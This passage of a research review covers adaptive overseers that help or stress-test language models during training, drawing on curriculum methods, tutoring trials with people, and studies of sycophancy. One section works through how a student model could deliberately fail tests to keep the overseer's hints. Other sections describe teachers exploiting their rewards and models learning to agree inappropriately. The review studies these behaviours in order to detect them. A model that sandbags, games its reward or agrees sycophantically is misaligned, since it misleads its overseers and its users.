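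On a set of grid-world tasks, HAP's student scored 0.527 overall, compared with 0.493 for the best alternative. On the hardest of those tasks, HAP's student scored 0.20, the same as a student given the tasks in a fixed order from easy to hard. In a study with 30 people, those who learned the grid world from HAP's lessons did about as well as those who learned it from an expert's.

SOAR's reward is closer to what a helpful overseer should optimize. Teacher and student start as copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the goal is to solve problems that the model failed 128 times. The teacher never sees those problems. It writes 64 practice problems with answers, and a copy of the student trains on them for ten steps. The teacher's reward is the change in that copy's accuracy on a sample of the hard problems. The student then reverts to its earlier state unless recent rewards have averaged more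 than one percentage point, in which case the trained copy becomes the new starting point.

Students that trained directly on hard problems from the MATH benchmark solved 9.6% of unseen ones at least once in 32 attempts. Adding SOAR's practice problems raised this by 9.3 points, although only 32.8% of the practice problems had fully correct solutions. Sundaram and colleagues also trained three teachers to write problems of moderate difficulty. Their solutions were correct more often (55%), but their problems were much less varied and helped students less. Students of one of these teachers made little or no progress.

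Measuring improvement takes a lot of compute. *CompassPlay* (2026) reports that a reimplementation of SOAR took 109 GPU-hours for 20 steps, while its own method took 95 GPU-hours for 200 steps. CompassPlay estimates a task's value without training on it, by checking whether the task would push the student's weights in the same direction as a set of reference problems. It can therefore distinguish between tasks with equal pass rates, and it beat a reward for difficulty by 1.5 points on coding and 2.7 on mathematics. *GASP* (2026) adds that SOAR's reward can be sparse or noisy when the target problems are extremely hard.

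Teachers can also exploit their rewards. In theorem proving, CompassPlay's task-writer could see its reference theorem. Before the designers added a factor for novelty, near copies of that theorem made up 96% of the eligible problems it wrote by iteration 75. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) found that when the task-writer's reward depended only on the solver's performance, the problems got worse over long runs. *The Assistance Dilemma* (2026) trains tutors on how much a simulated student learns, and reports that the way learning is measured determines whether the reward favours teaching or giving answers. For example, a test that repeated the same problem would favour a tutor that gave away the answer.

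### A rule with three bands

A simple switching rule needs only the student's unaided pass rate. The overseer helps the student when the rate is low, challenges it when the rate is high, and otherwise leaves it to practise. The overseer could measure the rate for each skill with 16 attempts at ordinary tasks, without hints or attacks. Including attacked attempts would make a successful attack look like a loss of competence.

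If the true pass rate is p, the standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/16), or 0.125 at a pass rate of 50%. Narrow bands would make the overseer respond mostly to chance. Suppose it helps when the estimate is below 45% and challenges when the estimate is above 55%. A student whose true pass rate stayed at 50% would get help after 40% of checks, a challenge after another 40%, and ordinary practice after the remaining 20%. The overseer would change modes at 64% of checks.

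Halving the standard error takes 64 attempts. A cheaper remedy is to set separate thresholds for entering and leaving each mode:

| Current mode | Passes out of 16 | Next mode |
|---|---|---|
| Practice | 4 or fewer | Help |
| Help | 8 or more | Practice |
| Practice | 14 or more | Challenge |
| Challenge | 10 or fewer | Practice |

A practising student with a true pass rate of 50% would now switch modes after only 4% of checks. The gap between thresholds matters most for a student near a boundary. If the true rate is 25% and the overseer both starts and stops helping at four passes, it reverses its decision between consecutive checks 47% of the time. If it waits for eight passes before it stops helping, it stops too early at only 3% of checks. However, the higher threshold also delays the end of help for a student that has improved. A student whose true rate has risen to 45% meets the threshold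 only 44% of the time.

Published thresholds vary widely. Cog-DRIFT makes a problem harder once the model solves it 50% of the time, and RLVE waits until 90%, while *OpenSIR* (2025) has its teacher aim for problems that the student solves about 70% of the time. Even at 90%, 57% of groups of eight attempts contain both passes and failures, so the need for a training signal doesn't determine which threshold to use. The threshold matters more in a system like Cog-DRIFT, which can't move a problem back down, than in one that can.

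The amount of help should also vary within the low band. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (2026) tested having a teacher replace one step of a student's solution. This helped most on problems of intermediate difficulty and little when every attempt had failed, probably because those attempts contained several mistakes. A student that almost never succeeds may need an easier task or a longer hint. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) instead makes mastered problems difficult again by having the student continue from an incorrect attempt.

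### Separate skills and reserved tests

This rule can also fail when it relies on an average pass rate. A student that passes 95% of algebra problems and 5% of geometry problems would get ordinary practice in both. The spread of levels in RLVE suggests that such differences are common. Zhang and colleagues' AutoScaffold already adjusts its hints separately for different groups of problems.

Estimating a pass rate for each skill separately takes more data. Three hundred and twenty attempts give one overall pass rate with a standard error of less than 0.03, but dividing them among 20 skills leaves only 16 attempts each. If the true rate for every skill were 50%, the overseer would switch at least one skill by mistake in 56% of checks, even with the wider thresholds. Requiring the same result twice in a row would prevent nearly all of these errors but would also delay justified switches. The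 overseer could reuse older attempts, though the student has changed since then. *DARE* (2026) corrects for this by reweighting old attempts to match the current student, and its estimates came close to those from fresh attempts.

The overseer should measure competence on tasks held out of training, because a student can memorize the tasks it practises. It also needs a second held-out set that never influences its decisions. Otherwise, it may choose whatever suits the first set.

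A check on each change, like RLAnything's, also needs enough attempts. Suppose a student passes a task 95% of the time, and a rewrite meant to make the task harder has no effect. With 16 attempts at each version, the rewrite would score lower by chance about 32% of the time, and the overseer would accept it.

### When the checker is wrong

Tasks that a student always fails are the most likely to contain errors. Of the 8,922 problems that Qwen never solved in Cog-DRIFT's initial selection, GPT-5.4 judged only 5,922 to be complete and answerable. Some referred to missing figures, and others had incorrect answer keys. Chen and colleagues kept only the 958 for which GPT-5.4's most common answer matched the key. This filter probably also removed some sound but difficult problems. Even so, Llama scored 32.2% on a standard mathematics test after training on the 958, compared with 24.2% after training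 on all 8,922. Qwen's score hardly changed.

An overseer that relied on pass rates would have given much of its help on these faulty problems. No hint can teach a student to solve a problem with a missing figure, and when the answer key is wrong, a strong enough hint may teach the student to give that wrong answer. If the student keeps failing a task despite substantial help, the overseer should have the task checked before helping further.

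*Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) shows that bad tasks can make training fail. The model writes short programs and learns to predict their output. A filter runs each program twice and rejects it if it crashes or the two outputs differ. With the filter, accuracy rose from about 14% to between 67% and 71%. Without it, accuracy fell below 1%, even when the reward came from running the programs, because many programs had no single correct output.

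In some runs, the student earned rewards when its attempts agreed with one another. Without the filter, agreement reached nearly 100% while accuracy fell to almost zero. An overseer that treated agreement as success would have moved this student to the challenge band just as its training collapsed.

### A student that fails on purpose

A student could also underperform deliberately to keep the overseer's help. Suppose hints raise its pass rate from 60% to 90%. The overseer tests it without hints on one attempt in five, and withdraws the hints if it passes more than 50% of these tests. If the student does its best, it loses the hints and passes 60% of the time. If it fails enough tests to score 40% on them, it keeps the hints and passes 80% of all its attempts.

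GRPO doesn't directly reward deliberate failure, because a failure scores lower than a success at the same task. The risk is greater if rewards depend on results across many tasks, or if the student understands the overseer's rule and has its own reasons to avoid harder training. In other settings, researchers have found that some language models deliberately do worse on tests when the prompt gives them a reason to. The experiments described here were not designed to test for deliberate failure.

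The same pattern can arise without any strategy. If training with hints weakens the student's unaided performance, as it did in one run reported in the ADHint paper, the overseer adds more hints and makes the problem worse. Whatever the cause, an aided pass rate that rises while the unaided rate falls is a warning sign.

An overseer could withdraw help from randomly chosen skills for a while, regardless of the student's scores. This would make failing on purpose less useful to the student and let the overseer see whether performance recovers. The overseer could also hide its tests among ordinary practice tasks, so the student can't tell which attempts determine its help.

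### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have tested an overseer that helps a model with safety behaviour when the model struggles and attacks it when it does well. Two recent systems combine teaching with attacks in other ways. In *Adversarial Self-Distillation* (2026), attacks concentrate on behaviours that still fail, and the student learns to match a teacher's probability of recovering from them. The student eventually recovered more often than its first teacher, but the final models still refused many ordinary requests. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (2026), a teacher model analyses successful attacks, explaining the attacker's goal, why the wording worked and how to resist it, and the student trains on a thousand of these explanations. Neither result shows whether the timing of help and attacks matters.

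To test whether adapting to a model improves its training, researchers could train four copies of it with the same amount of computing, drawing on the same set of attacks and kinds of help. One copy would get only help, such as a written explanation of a disguised request, and another would face only attacks. A third would switch between the two according to its own unaided performance. A fourth would follow the third copy's exact schedule regardless of its own results, which would make it the most informative comparison. If the third did better than the fourth, the benefit would come from adapting to the model's performance and not just from mixing help with attacks.

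The researchers would need to repeat each condition several times, because differences between training runs could easily exceed the effect. They would then remove all help and test the models against new attackers, on harmless requests that resemble attacks, and on ordinary tasks that use tools. The tests should also include users who insist on wrong answers, since a model that learned to follow its overseer's explanations might follow those users too.

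## What trials with human learners show

Education researchers have spent decades on a human version of the missing experiment, teaching some learners with help that adjusts to each person and others without it, then comparing what they can do. In *Exploring the Assistance Dilemma in Experiments with Cognitive Tutors* (2007), Koedinger and Aleven gave the name "assistance dilemma" to the question of when a tutor should give help and when it should withhold it. Maniktala, Chi and Barnes summarise the harm from each mistake in *Enhancing a Student Productivity Model for Adaptive Problem-Solving Assistance* (2022): too little help wastes the student's time and causes frustration, while too much leads to shallow learning and weakens the motivation to work alone.

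A moderate amount of help is often best. Maniktala and colleagues describe an experiment in which McLaren and colleagues compared three levels of help in chemistry. Students learned most at the middle level, which gave less help than complete worked examples but more than solving problems without a tutor. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* argues that the best level depends on the goal of the lesson and what the student already knows, so neither direct instruction nor discovery can be right in general.

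### More help after failure, less after success

Contingent tutoring is the classic way to find the right level for each student. *The Why?* (Wood, 2021), a 2002 talk by the psychologist who ran the original experiment, sets out five levels of help. The right-hand column shows how a tutor might apply them to the equation x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0.

| Level | What the tutor does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makes a general comment | "I'm not sure about that. Have another go." |
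| 2 | Suggests something specific | "Look for a substitution that makes this simpler." |
| 3 | Adds a gesture to the suggestion | Says the same and points to x⁴ and x² |
| 4 | Offers a choice of next steps | "Should t stand for x or for x²?" |
| 5 | Demonstrates the step | Writes t = x² and t² − 3t + 1 = 0 |

If a student fails after a level 2 suggestion, the tutor moves straight to level 3. If the student then succeeds, the tutor drops to level 1 or 2 the next time the same difficulty comes up. Wood treats each choice as a hypothesis about how much help the student needs. The record of these choices therefore also measures that need, and Wood points out that someone who could see a perfectly contingent tutor but not the students could tell which of two students was struggling.

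In an encouraging early study by Wood and Middleton (1975), described in VanLehn (2007), young children who were taught to assemble a puzzle learned most from tutors who gave just enough information for the next step. Three tutors mostly showed the children the whole solution and asked them to copy it, which Wood and Middleton called "disastrous". The tutors chose their own methods, though, so children who learned quickly may have been easier to teach with just enough help.

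The 1978 experiment by Wood, Wood and Middleton avoided this problem by assigning the methods. A tutor taught 32 children, aged three and four, with contingent help, spoken instructions, demonstrations, or a mixture of demonstrations and general prompts. The children who had contingent help did best when they later worked alone. But the four groups were small, and a much larger repeat by Smit and colleagues found no such benefit.

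Whether contingent help works may depend on other conditions. *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency* (Hou, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which highly contingent support improved achievement only when teachers helped infrequently. Wood concedes that some children make extraordinary progress with poor tutoring, and that contingency matters most for those who struggle.

Wood's doubts about timing began when he tried to build a computer tutor. The commercial systems he found intervened after a fixed time or number of attempts, but he couldn't say in advance how long a particular child should struggle. He and Heather Wood therefore let children ask for help, and the computer controlled only how much they got. The children then had to judge when they needed help, but research on help-seeking suggests that those who know least are less likely to ask when they need it and less able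 to use it when they get it.

### When help gets in the way

Help that benefits a beginner can slow down someone more advanced, which researchers call the expertise reversal effect. In *When Problem Solving Is Superior to Studying Worked Examples* (2001), Kalyuga, Chandler and colleagues taught apprentices in mechanical trades to program relay circuits. At first, the apprentices learned more by studying worked examples than by solving problems. As they gained experience, this advantage disappeared, and solving problems eventually became the better method. The usual explanation is that a worked example spares a beginner a difficult search for the solution, while an expert has to put effort into reading familiar steps.

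Salden, Aleven and colleagues tested whether a tutor should switch from worked examples to independent problem-solving as the student improves. *The Expertise Reversal Effect and Worked Examples in Tutored Problem Solving* (2010) reports their two experiments, one in a laboratory and one in a classroom. One version of a geometry tutor gave only problems. A second replaced worked steps with problems on a fixed schedule, and a third replaced them when the student showed that they understood the examples. Both experiments found some evidence that the third version taught best. This is some of the more direct evidence for adapting, because the second and third versions gave the same kind of help and differed in when they withdrew it.

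The type of hint can matter as well as the amount. *Data-Driven Hints in Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Tithi, Fazeli and colleagues, 2026) describes "waypoints", hints that give a student a target several steps ahead instead of the next step. Waypoints made students with more prior knowledge more efficient but slightly increased the mental load on weaker students. A tutor that could only make its hints longer or shorter could not adjust for this difference.

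### Predicting when a student needs a hint

Maniktala and colleagues built a tutor that offers help, without waiting for a request, to undergraduates learning to write logic proofs. Each step in a proof derives a new statement from earlier ones. The system, HelpNeed, uses past students' proofs to judge whether a step is efficient, which means it leaves the student in at least as good a position as at the start of the problem. A step counts as slow if it takes longer than 75% of steps. HelpNeed judges that a student needs help after a slow, inefficient step or a run of quick, inefficient ones, but not after a single quick, inefficient step, because the student may be testing a guess.

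At the start of each step, a predictor estimates whether the student is about to need help. If so, the tutor suggests a statement, and the student has to work out how to derive it. In an earlier version, students who followed these hints produced efficient steps, and the predictor seems to have counted those steps as evidence of skill. Students then often didn't get help they still needed. Maniktala and colleagues corrected this by giving hinted steps half credit. If a hinted step raises the proof's quality score from 81 to 87, for example, the predictor records 84. On the same students' data, the share of steps where the predictor missed a need for help fell from 11.5% to 7.1%.

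A trial of the new version randomly assigned 84 students to a tutor with or without unsolicited hints. Both groups could ask for hints during training. The results cover the 73 students who finished and had usable data.

| Average per student | With unsolicited hints | Without unsolicited hints |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 64 minutes | 90 minutes |
| Training steps showing a need for help | 25 | 43 |
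| Correct rule applications on the final test | 76% | 71% |
| Total length of proofs on the final test | 39 statements | 44 statements |
| Time on the final test | 31 minutes | 30 minutes |

The clearest benefit is that training was 26 minutes shorter. The evidence for better learning is weaker. Accuracy on the final test differed with a p-value of 0.04, but that is from a one-sided test, which looks for a difference in only one direction. A two-sided test would give about 0.08. The difference in proof length was only marginally significant.

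The experiment also can't separate the effect of the hints' timing from the effect of their number. Students with the adaptive tutor received an average of 37 hints, including those they requested, compared with nine in the other group. Maniktala and colleagues wanted a third group that got the same number of hints at random times, but considered this impractical because nobody knows beforehand how many hints each student will get. They could instead have paired students and given one student hints on the schedule the tutor had chosen for the other.

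### A tutor that learned from children

Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, had a program learn when to help children in grades 3 to 5. The children had to work out whether a box of chocolates was too heavy for a boat. They could talk to a friendly monster guide that replied with a direct hint, a guiding question, encouragement or a smiley face. The program chose among these replies using eight pieces of information, including the child's first test score, math anxiety and failed attempts at the current step.

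The program's reward was mainly the child's improvement between two eight-point tests. It fell slightly with each hint and rose slightly whenever the child marked a reply as helpful. If the child quit, the reward fell by eight points.

In the first study, 258 children with the guide improved by an average of 0.84 points, and 68 children in the control group improved by 0.44. In the second, which used a fixed policy distilled from the first study's data, 17 children with the guide improved by 0.70 points, while 18 without it got worse by 0.22. Neither difference was statistically significant.

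The title refers to the children who scored between 0 and 2 on the first test. With the guide, these children gained about two points in both studies. In the second study, they did significantly better than similar children in the control group, but this result is based on about a dozen children and is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. The studies therefore suggest that the guide helps lower-scoring children, but they don't establish it.

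Even a solid benefit wouldn't show that adapting caused it, because the control group had no guide, hints or story, and any of these could have helped the children who did better. Low scorers also found the guided version more engaging, rating it about 3.3 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.7.

The program gave direct hints more often to children with higher first scores and guiding questions more often to anxious children with low scores, the opposite of what a simple rule would predict. Ruan and colleagues suggest that stronger children may need less of the struggle involved in learning something new. The policy varied a great deal and had not settled by the end of the first study, so these patterns are better treated as ideas to test than as rules for an overseer.

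### When learners lean on the help

Tutoring software that gives hints on request usually makes each hint more specific than the last, and the final hint gives the answer. Some students click through to it without trying to understand the earlier hints. Researchers call this help abuse, or gaming the system. In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues observed classrooms that used a mathematics tutor. Students who gamed the system more often had lower final test scores, and this link was as strong as the one between prior knowledge and test scores. No other off-task behaviour had nearly as strong a link with poor learning. This doesn't show that gaming caused the low scores, since students who are already struggling may game more.

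Giving hints at the right time may not stop students from abusing them. In the HelpNeed trial, students with the adaptive tutor asked for hints they didn't appear to need on 5.5% of steps, compared with 1.2% in the trial of the earlier predictor. The overall rate of apparent abuse was no higher than in the trial's own control group, but some students with the adaptive tutor asked for a hint when only the conclusion was left to write, which nobody in the control group did. Maniktala and colleagues suspect that helpful interruptions made students rely on hints more. They also mention the stress of the Covid-19 lockdown, which began during the trial.

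Teaching students how to ask for help may work better. Tithi and colleagues describe the Help Tutor, which gave students feedback on their mistakes in using hints. The students got better at using hints, and they were still better with new material a month later, after the feedback had stopped.

*Generative AI without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, tested what happens when students lose AI help. Nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a GPT-4 tutor or with neither. The tutor had instructions to give hints instead of answers, and teachers' notes on common mistakes. The chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. On an exam without AI, the chatbot group scored 17% lower than students who had never had access, and the tutor group scored about the same as those students.

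The tutor's safeguards thus prevented most of the harm, but although students who used it did far better in practice, they showed no clear gain on the exam. An overseer that judged these students by their practice scores would have ranked both AI groups above the control group. Hou and colleagues cite a similar result in programming, where an unrestricted assistant and a tutor that couldn't write code both raised students' task scores without improving what they learned.

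### A tutor that escalates and fades

Hou and colleagues implemented contingent tutoring with a language model. They analyzed results from 131 adults who each completed three short Python tasks, with a different tutor for each task. The first tutor answered questions and wrote code on request. The second only asked questions, unless the learner gave up or the questioning went on too long. The third, the contingent tutor, divided each task into decisions, such as whether to add a surcharge before or after a discount.

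For each decision, the contingent tutor could ask the learner up to three times. It first pointed to where the answer was, then gave a specific hint, and finally worked through a similar problem. If the learner still made no progress, the tutor made that one decision itself and moved on. Whenever the learner made progress, the tutor went back to the lightest form of help.

| | Answers on request | Only asks questions | Escalates and fades |
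|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions where the learner asked it to write something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions where it put its own work in the learner's workspace | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Sessions counted as giving away the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |
| Effort spent on the approach, out of 5 | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration, out of 5 | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |

Learners were less frustrated with the contingent tutor than with the one that only asked questions, and they reported thinking about their approach just as much. The figures for giving away the answer are harder to compare because they count different events. For the first tutor, they count sessions in which it wrote a complete program. For the other two, they count sessions in which the learner gave up or the questioning reached its limit. The contingent tutor wrote about as many complete programs in the chat as the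 first tutor, 0.89 per session compared with 0.84.

The study didn't measure learning, so it can't show whether gradually reducing the help left people better able to program. Everyone in the analysis had completed all three tasks, and nobody took a later test without a tutor.

The trial by Hou and colleagues shows how difficult it is for a tutor to know when to fade, or reduce its help. The contingent tutor faded on 515 occasions, and only 282 of these followed an answer to its question. Often the learner had just pasted in a plan or a program. To check whether fading had been justified, the researchers measured what share of the decisions still open at that point the tutor later had to settle itself. This share was 30.3% after a full explanation and 25.9% after a pasted plan or program, so a full explanation wasn't a better sign that fading was justified. It was 65.0% when the learner had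 written about the wrong decision, although this covers only 20 decisions.

Hou and colleagues conclude that a tutor should fade its support when the learner's response addresses the right decision, even if the response is brief. The lowest figure, 20.4%, followed messages in which learners said only that they were fine. Those learners may have understood, or they may have moved on before the tutor could find out that they hadn't understood.

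### Tutors trained on simulated students

*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) and *Sherpa* also train tutors to adapt, but their students are language models. AdaTutor chooses among six kinds of help, including hints, worked examples and comparisons between wrong and correct reasoning. Its simulated students keep a record of which concepts they have mastered and which they misunderstand. During training, the system tries one response of each kind, samples ten student attempts after each, and trains the tutor to imitate the response that led to the most correct answers.

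After up to five turns of tutoring, AdaTutor's students solved 72.7% of problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Students solved 66.4% under the best fixed strategy, which was always giving a worked example, and 8.4% when the tutor always gave a hint. AdaTutor also beat the best fixed strategy by 2.6 points on another mathematics set and by 10.1 points on science questions.

Seeing the conversation helped the tutor with mathematics. Accuracy on GSM8K fell to 50.6% when the tutor couldn't see it. But on the science questions, a tutor that saw only the problem and its solution scored 66.7%, while one that also saw the whole conversation scored 63.9%. Some of AdaTutor's advantage may therefore come from matching the help to the problem rather than to the student.

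These scores count a problem as solved if the student gets it right while the tutor is still helping. The tutor is also trained for immediate success, and on GSM8K it opened with a worked example 80.5% of the time. Bastani and colleagues' chatbot also raised immediate success. A tutor for people would need a reward based on what they can later do without help.

Sherpa adapts to how students like to learn. For example, one simulated student wants to compare two methods, and another wants to know why a step is valid. If the tutor's message doesn't fit the student's preference, a filter blocks it and the student complains, for instance by asking for a step-by-step plan. A second filter blocks messages that reveal the final answer but allows intermediate steps.

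With the trained tutor, the students answered 69.0% of test problems correctly, compared with 48.6% with the same tutor before training and 36% with no tutoring. The student's weights never changed and the tutoring conversation stayed in its prompt during the test, so the result measures how useful the conversation was, rather than what the student could retain without it. The student's complaints also make its needs much easier for the tutor to discover than those of a person who is confused and doesn't know why.

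People took part in Sherpa's evaluation only as judges. Ninety-six high-school teachers compared replies from the tutor before and after training. They preferred the trained tutor's reply in 728 of 960 judgements and the original's in 187, with 45 ties. But training also reduced the tutor's accuracy at locating a student's mistake, from 37.1% to 30.3% on a separate test.

### What carries over to models

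The most useful lesson for an overseer is about how to count a model's successes with help. Unaided tests already guard against mistaking these successes for skill, but discounting them between tests, as the second HelpNeed predictor does, could also help. That predictor's discount of one half was based on the structure of logic hints, so an overseer would have to estimate its own.

The expertise reversal effect has a close parallel in GRPO, though the cause differs. Unneeded explanations take up a human expert's time, whereas helping a GRPO student that already solves most problems removes its training signal. The human trials therefore support withdrawing help as competence grows, but they don't establish the pass rate at which an overseer should do so.

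Researchers can also run much better experiments on models than on people. Ruan and colleagues had to compare different children, and Hou and colleagues had to give each person a new task with every tutor because nobody can unlearn a task. Resetting a model, or testing copies of it thousands of times, avoids both problems. Replaying one copy's schedule of hints to another would also settle the question of timing that the HelpNeed trial left open.

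Other results may not transfer to models because they depend on how people feel. Ruan and colleagues' guide may have worked by keeping struggling children interested, and Hou and colleagues count lower frustration as one of their tutor's main benefits. Wood notes that intense intellectual work exhausts people after about 20 minutes. A model under training doesn't get tired or quit, so an overseer doesn't need to encourage it. The overseer can also let the model fail for much longer than a teacher could let a human student fail, if the extra computation is acceptable.

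The human trials provide the least evidence about stress-testing. The tutors in these trials challenge a student by setting a harder problem, asking a question or holding back an answer. They don't disguise a dangerous request or insist that a correct solution is wrong. The trials therefore apply to an overseer's choice between helping a model and leaving it to work alone, and guidance on when to start attacking the model has to come from elsewhere.

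## Whether help teaches a model to agree

The high-school students who practised with a chatbot did worse once they lost it. A model that practises with hints may have a different problem if it still receives advice but the advice becomes less reliable. An overseer's hints are usually right, so a model that follows them usually earns a reward. It may then learn to trust the source of the advice instead of checking the advice itself, and later give the same trust to a user who is wrong.

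Some steps in this chain have evidence behind them, while others are still arguments.

| Step | Support |
|---|---|
| Hints are usually right | True by design, since most come from correct solutions |
| Attempts with a right hint pass more often | Measured in many of the helping experiments |
| Training makes the student follow hints more | Theory, plus one experiment in which hint reliance rose when nothing penalised it |
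| The student trusts the source instead of checking the content | Argument |
| The trust extends to users who are wrong | Argument, plus a similar result from supervised training |

### Why checking may not pay

Suppose each hint names an answer, and the student would solve half the tasks alone. When a hint contradicts the student's own answer, the student checks it. It accepts 90% of the right hints that would correct a mistake and rejects 90% of the wrong hints that would replace a right answer. If a share q of all hints is right, checking gives a pass rate of 0.45 + 0.5q and following every hint gives q, so checking does better only if fewer than 90% of hints are right.

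On tasks that the student would solve only 10% of the time, checking gives 0.09 + 0.82q, so following every hint is better when more than half of the hints are right. These numbers are invented, but overseers do give most of their hints on tasks the student fails, where the student's own checking is worth least. If every hint is right, imperfect checking only lowers the student's reward.

Hints that only name a strategy, such as "try t = x²", should carry less of this risk, because the model can't earn the reward just by following them.

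### Telling good judgement from sycophancy

A student relies on a hint if it can solve x⁴ − 3x² + 1 = 0 only when the hint suggests substituting y = x², and a test without hints will reveal this. A student has accepted good advice if it finds two solutions, hears that there are four, and agrees after checking. A student is sycophantic if it finds all four but drops two because a user insists.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement. Its grader, a language model, classifies each response using a prior judgement of whether the user's claim is valid. Following wrong advice isn't always sycophantic, because a student that can't check a claim may reasonably defer to a source with a good record, even though it will sometimes be wrong as a result.

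An overseer can separate these cases by recording whether the student was right before it saw a hint and whether the hint was right. The table applies this test to three invented students, each with 50 tasks for each of the four combinations. The first four rows count changed answers.

| Student's first answer, and the hint | Best response | Discerning student | Compliant student | Stubborn student |
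|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right hint | Keep the answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer, wrong hint | Keep the answer | 5 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, right hint | Take the hint | 45 | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong answer, different wrong hint | Reject the hint | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| All answers changed, out of 200 | | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Right answers at the end, out of 200 | | 140 | 100 | 100 |

The discerning and compliant students both change 30% of their answers, so that rate can't distinguish them, and final accuracy can't distinguish the compliant student from the stubborn one. The second and third rows matter most, and an overseer has to report them separately.

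The overseer also needs a control for chance, because a student that passes a task half the time will often give a different answer on a second attempt even without a hint. The overseer should therefore ask some questions twice without a hint and compare how often answers change with and without one.

Real models respond to both right and wrong suggestions. In *Check My Work?* (2025), Chuck Arvin simulated students who mention an answer while asking a model for help. Right suggestions almost always raised the model's accuracy, and wrong ones almost always lowered it. On one question, the model gave the right option a probability of 63.7% when the student suggested nothing, but probability moved towards wrong options when the student mentioned them.

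### How models learn to agree

The usual explanation for sycophancy, including in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, is training on human preferences. In this kind of training, a reward model learns to predict which of two responses people prefer, and the language model then learns to score well with it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this increases agreement with false beliefs. In the simplest case, all agreeing responses receive one reward and all correcting responses receive another. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by

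e^(strength × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)),

where strength is how hard training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, agreement earns 0.5 more than correction, and the strength is 2. Agreement rises to 40%. A model that starts at 0.1% rises only to 0.27%, so firm knowledge gives some protection.

Shapira and colleagues also measured how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions on which a user holds a wrong view, and for each question generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses scored higher on average than the correcting ones. Choosing the highest-scoring of several responses made a model agree more on those questions and less on the rest.

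A correct automatic checker doesn't have this bias, because it fails any answer that adopts a wrong hint. But the underlying theorem covers any behaviour, including following hints, so when attempts that follow a hint earn more reward, training makes following hints more common on the training tasks. The theorem doesn't predict how the student will respond to a false claim if training never includes one.

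Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three collections of human preferences and found a weaker bias toward agreement than the usual explanation suggests. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right. They suggest that such data could reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward. Hints raise the same worry in a different setting, but the study didn't train a model to test it.

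Researchers tested whether a grader's criteria can teach a model to agree. From 3,602 values, they selected 20 that seemed likely to make a grader favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony. A language model wrote one set of criteria emphasising each value and another emphasising its opposite, and the researchers used GRPO to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B on each set. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on criteria emphasising the values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% for the others. The gap appeared for all 20 values and grew during training. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions, so the result shows the effect badly chosen criteria can have rather than the typical effect.

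Supportiveness had the largest gap, at 6 points. Its criteria penalised responses that "challenge the user's position". An overseer that graded open-ended answers this way could teach a model to agree even if it gave no hints.

### The pull of a suggestion and the firmness of an answer

Preference training also can't explain sycophancy that is present before it begins. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared 13 checkpoints, or saved versions, from five families of models. They ranged from base models, which have only learned to predict text, to finished assistants. For each multiple-choice question, Yao and colleagues measured how firmly the model held its answer as

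gap = log(probability of its own answer / probability of the suggested answer).

The push is the amount by which a suggestion shrinks this gap. A model switches to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

For example, one model might give its own answer a probability of 70% and the suggested answer 10%, which is a gap of 1.9. Another might give them 98% and 0.5%, a gap of 5.3. A push of 2.5 changes the first model's answer but not the second's, even though both gave the suggestion the same weight. The second model will be just as hard to correct when its answer is wrong.

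Training after the base stage made models firmer in their answers, typically multiplying the top answer's lead over the next-best one by between 2 and 20. Finished models therefore changed fewer answers when a wrong suggestion came with the question, but they didn't generally give the suggestion less weight. Base models already gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from a stranger who is usually wrong. In 196 of 200 comparisons, a base model and its finished version ranked two suggestions in the same order.

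The tendency to give in during a conversation had a different origin. When the user replied to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right," base models mostly kept right answers, while every later checkpoint gave them up more often than its base did at the same level of firmness. The tendency began with supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, which then reduced it in the Tülu 3 family.

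An overseer's hint resembles a suggestion included with a question more than an objection raised later in a conversation. Training with hints might therefore strengthen base models' existing deference to such suggestions without making the student give in to objections. These measurements can't show whether it does, because no two checkpoints differed only in whether training included hints.

### How models respond to cues and challenges

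In *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, Mehta (2026) added seven kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions, all suggesting wrong answers. Models chose the suggested answer most often, in 45.5% of trials, when the hint was "A user who is usually correct believes the answer is B." They chose it in 40.9% of trials when the hint was attributed to a textbook, and in 9.1% when the hint claimed that most people had chosen that answer.

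The 45.5% figure, from 50 of 110 trials, is an imperfect measure of sycophancy. Some models may have deferred because a user who is usually correct is worth listening to. The figure also includes any trials in which the model would have chosen the same wrong answer without the hint. Models mentioned this hint in their reasoning only 43.6% of the time, so an overseer that diagnoses the student by reading its attempts could miss the hint's influence.

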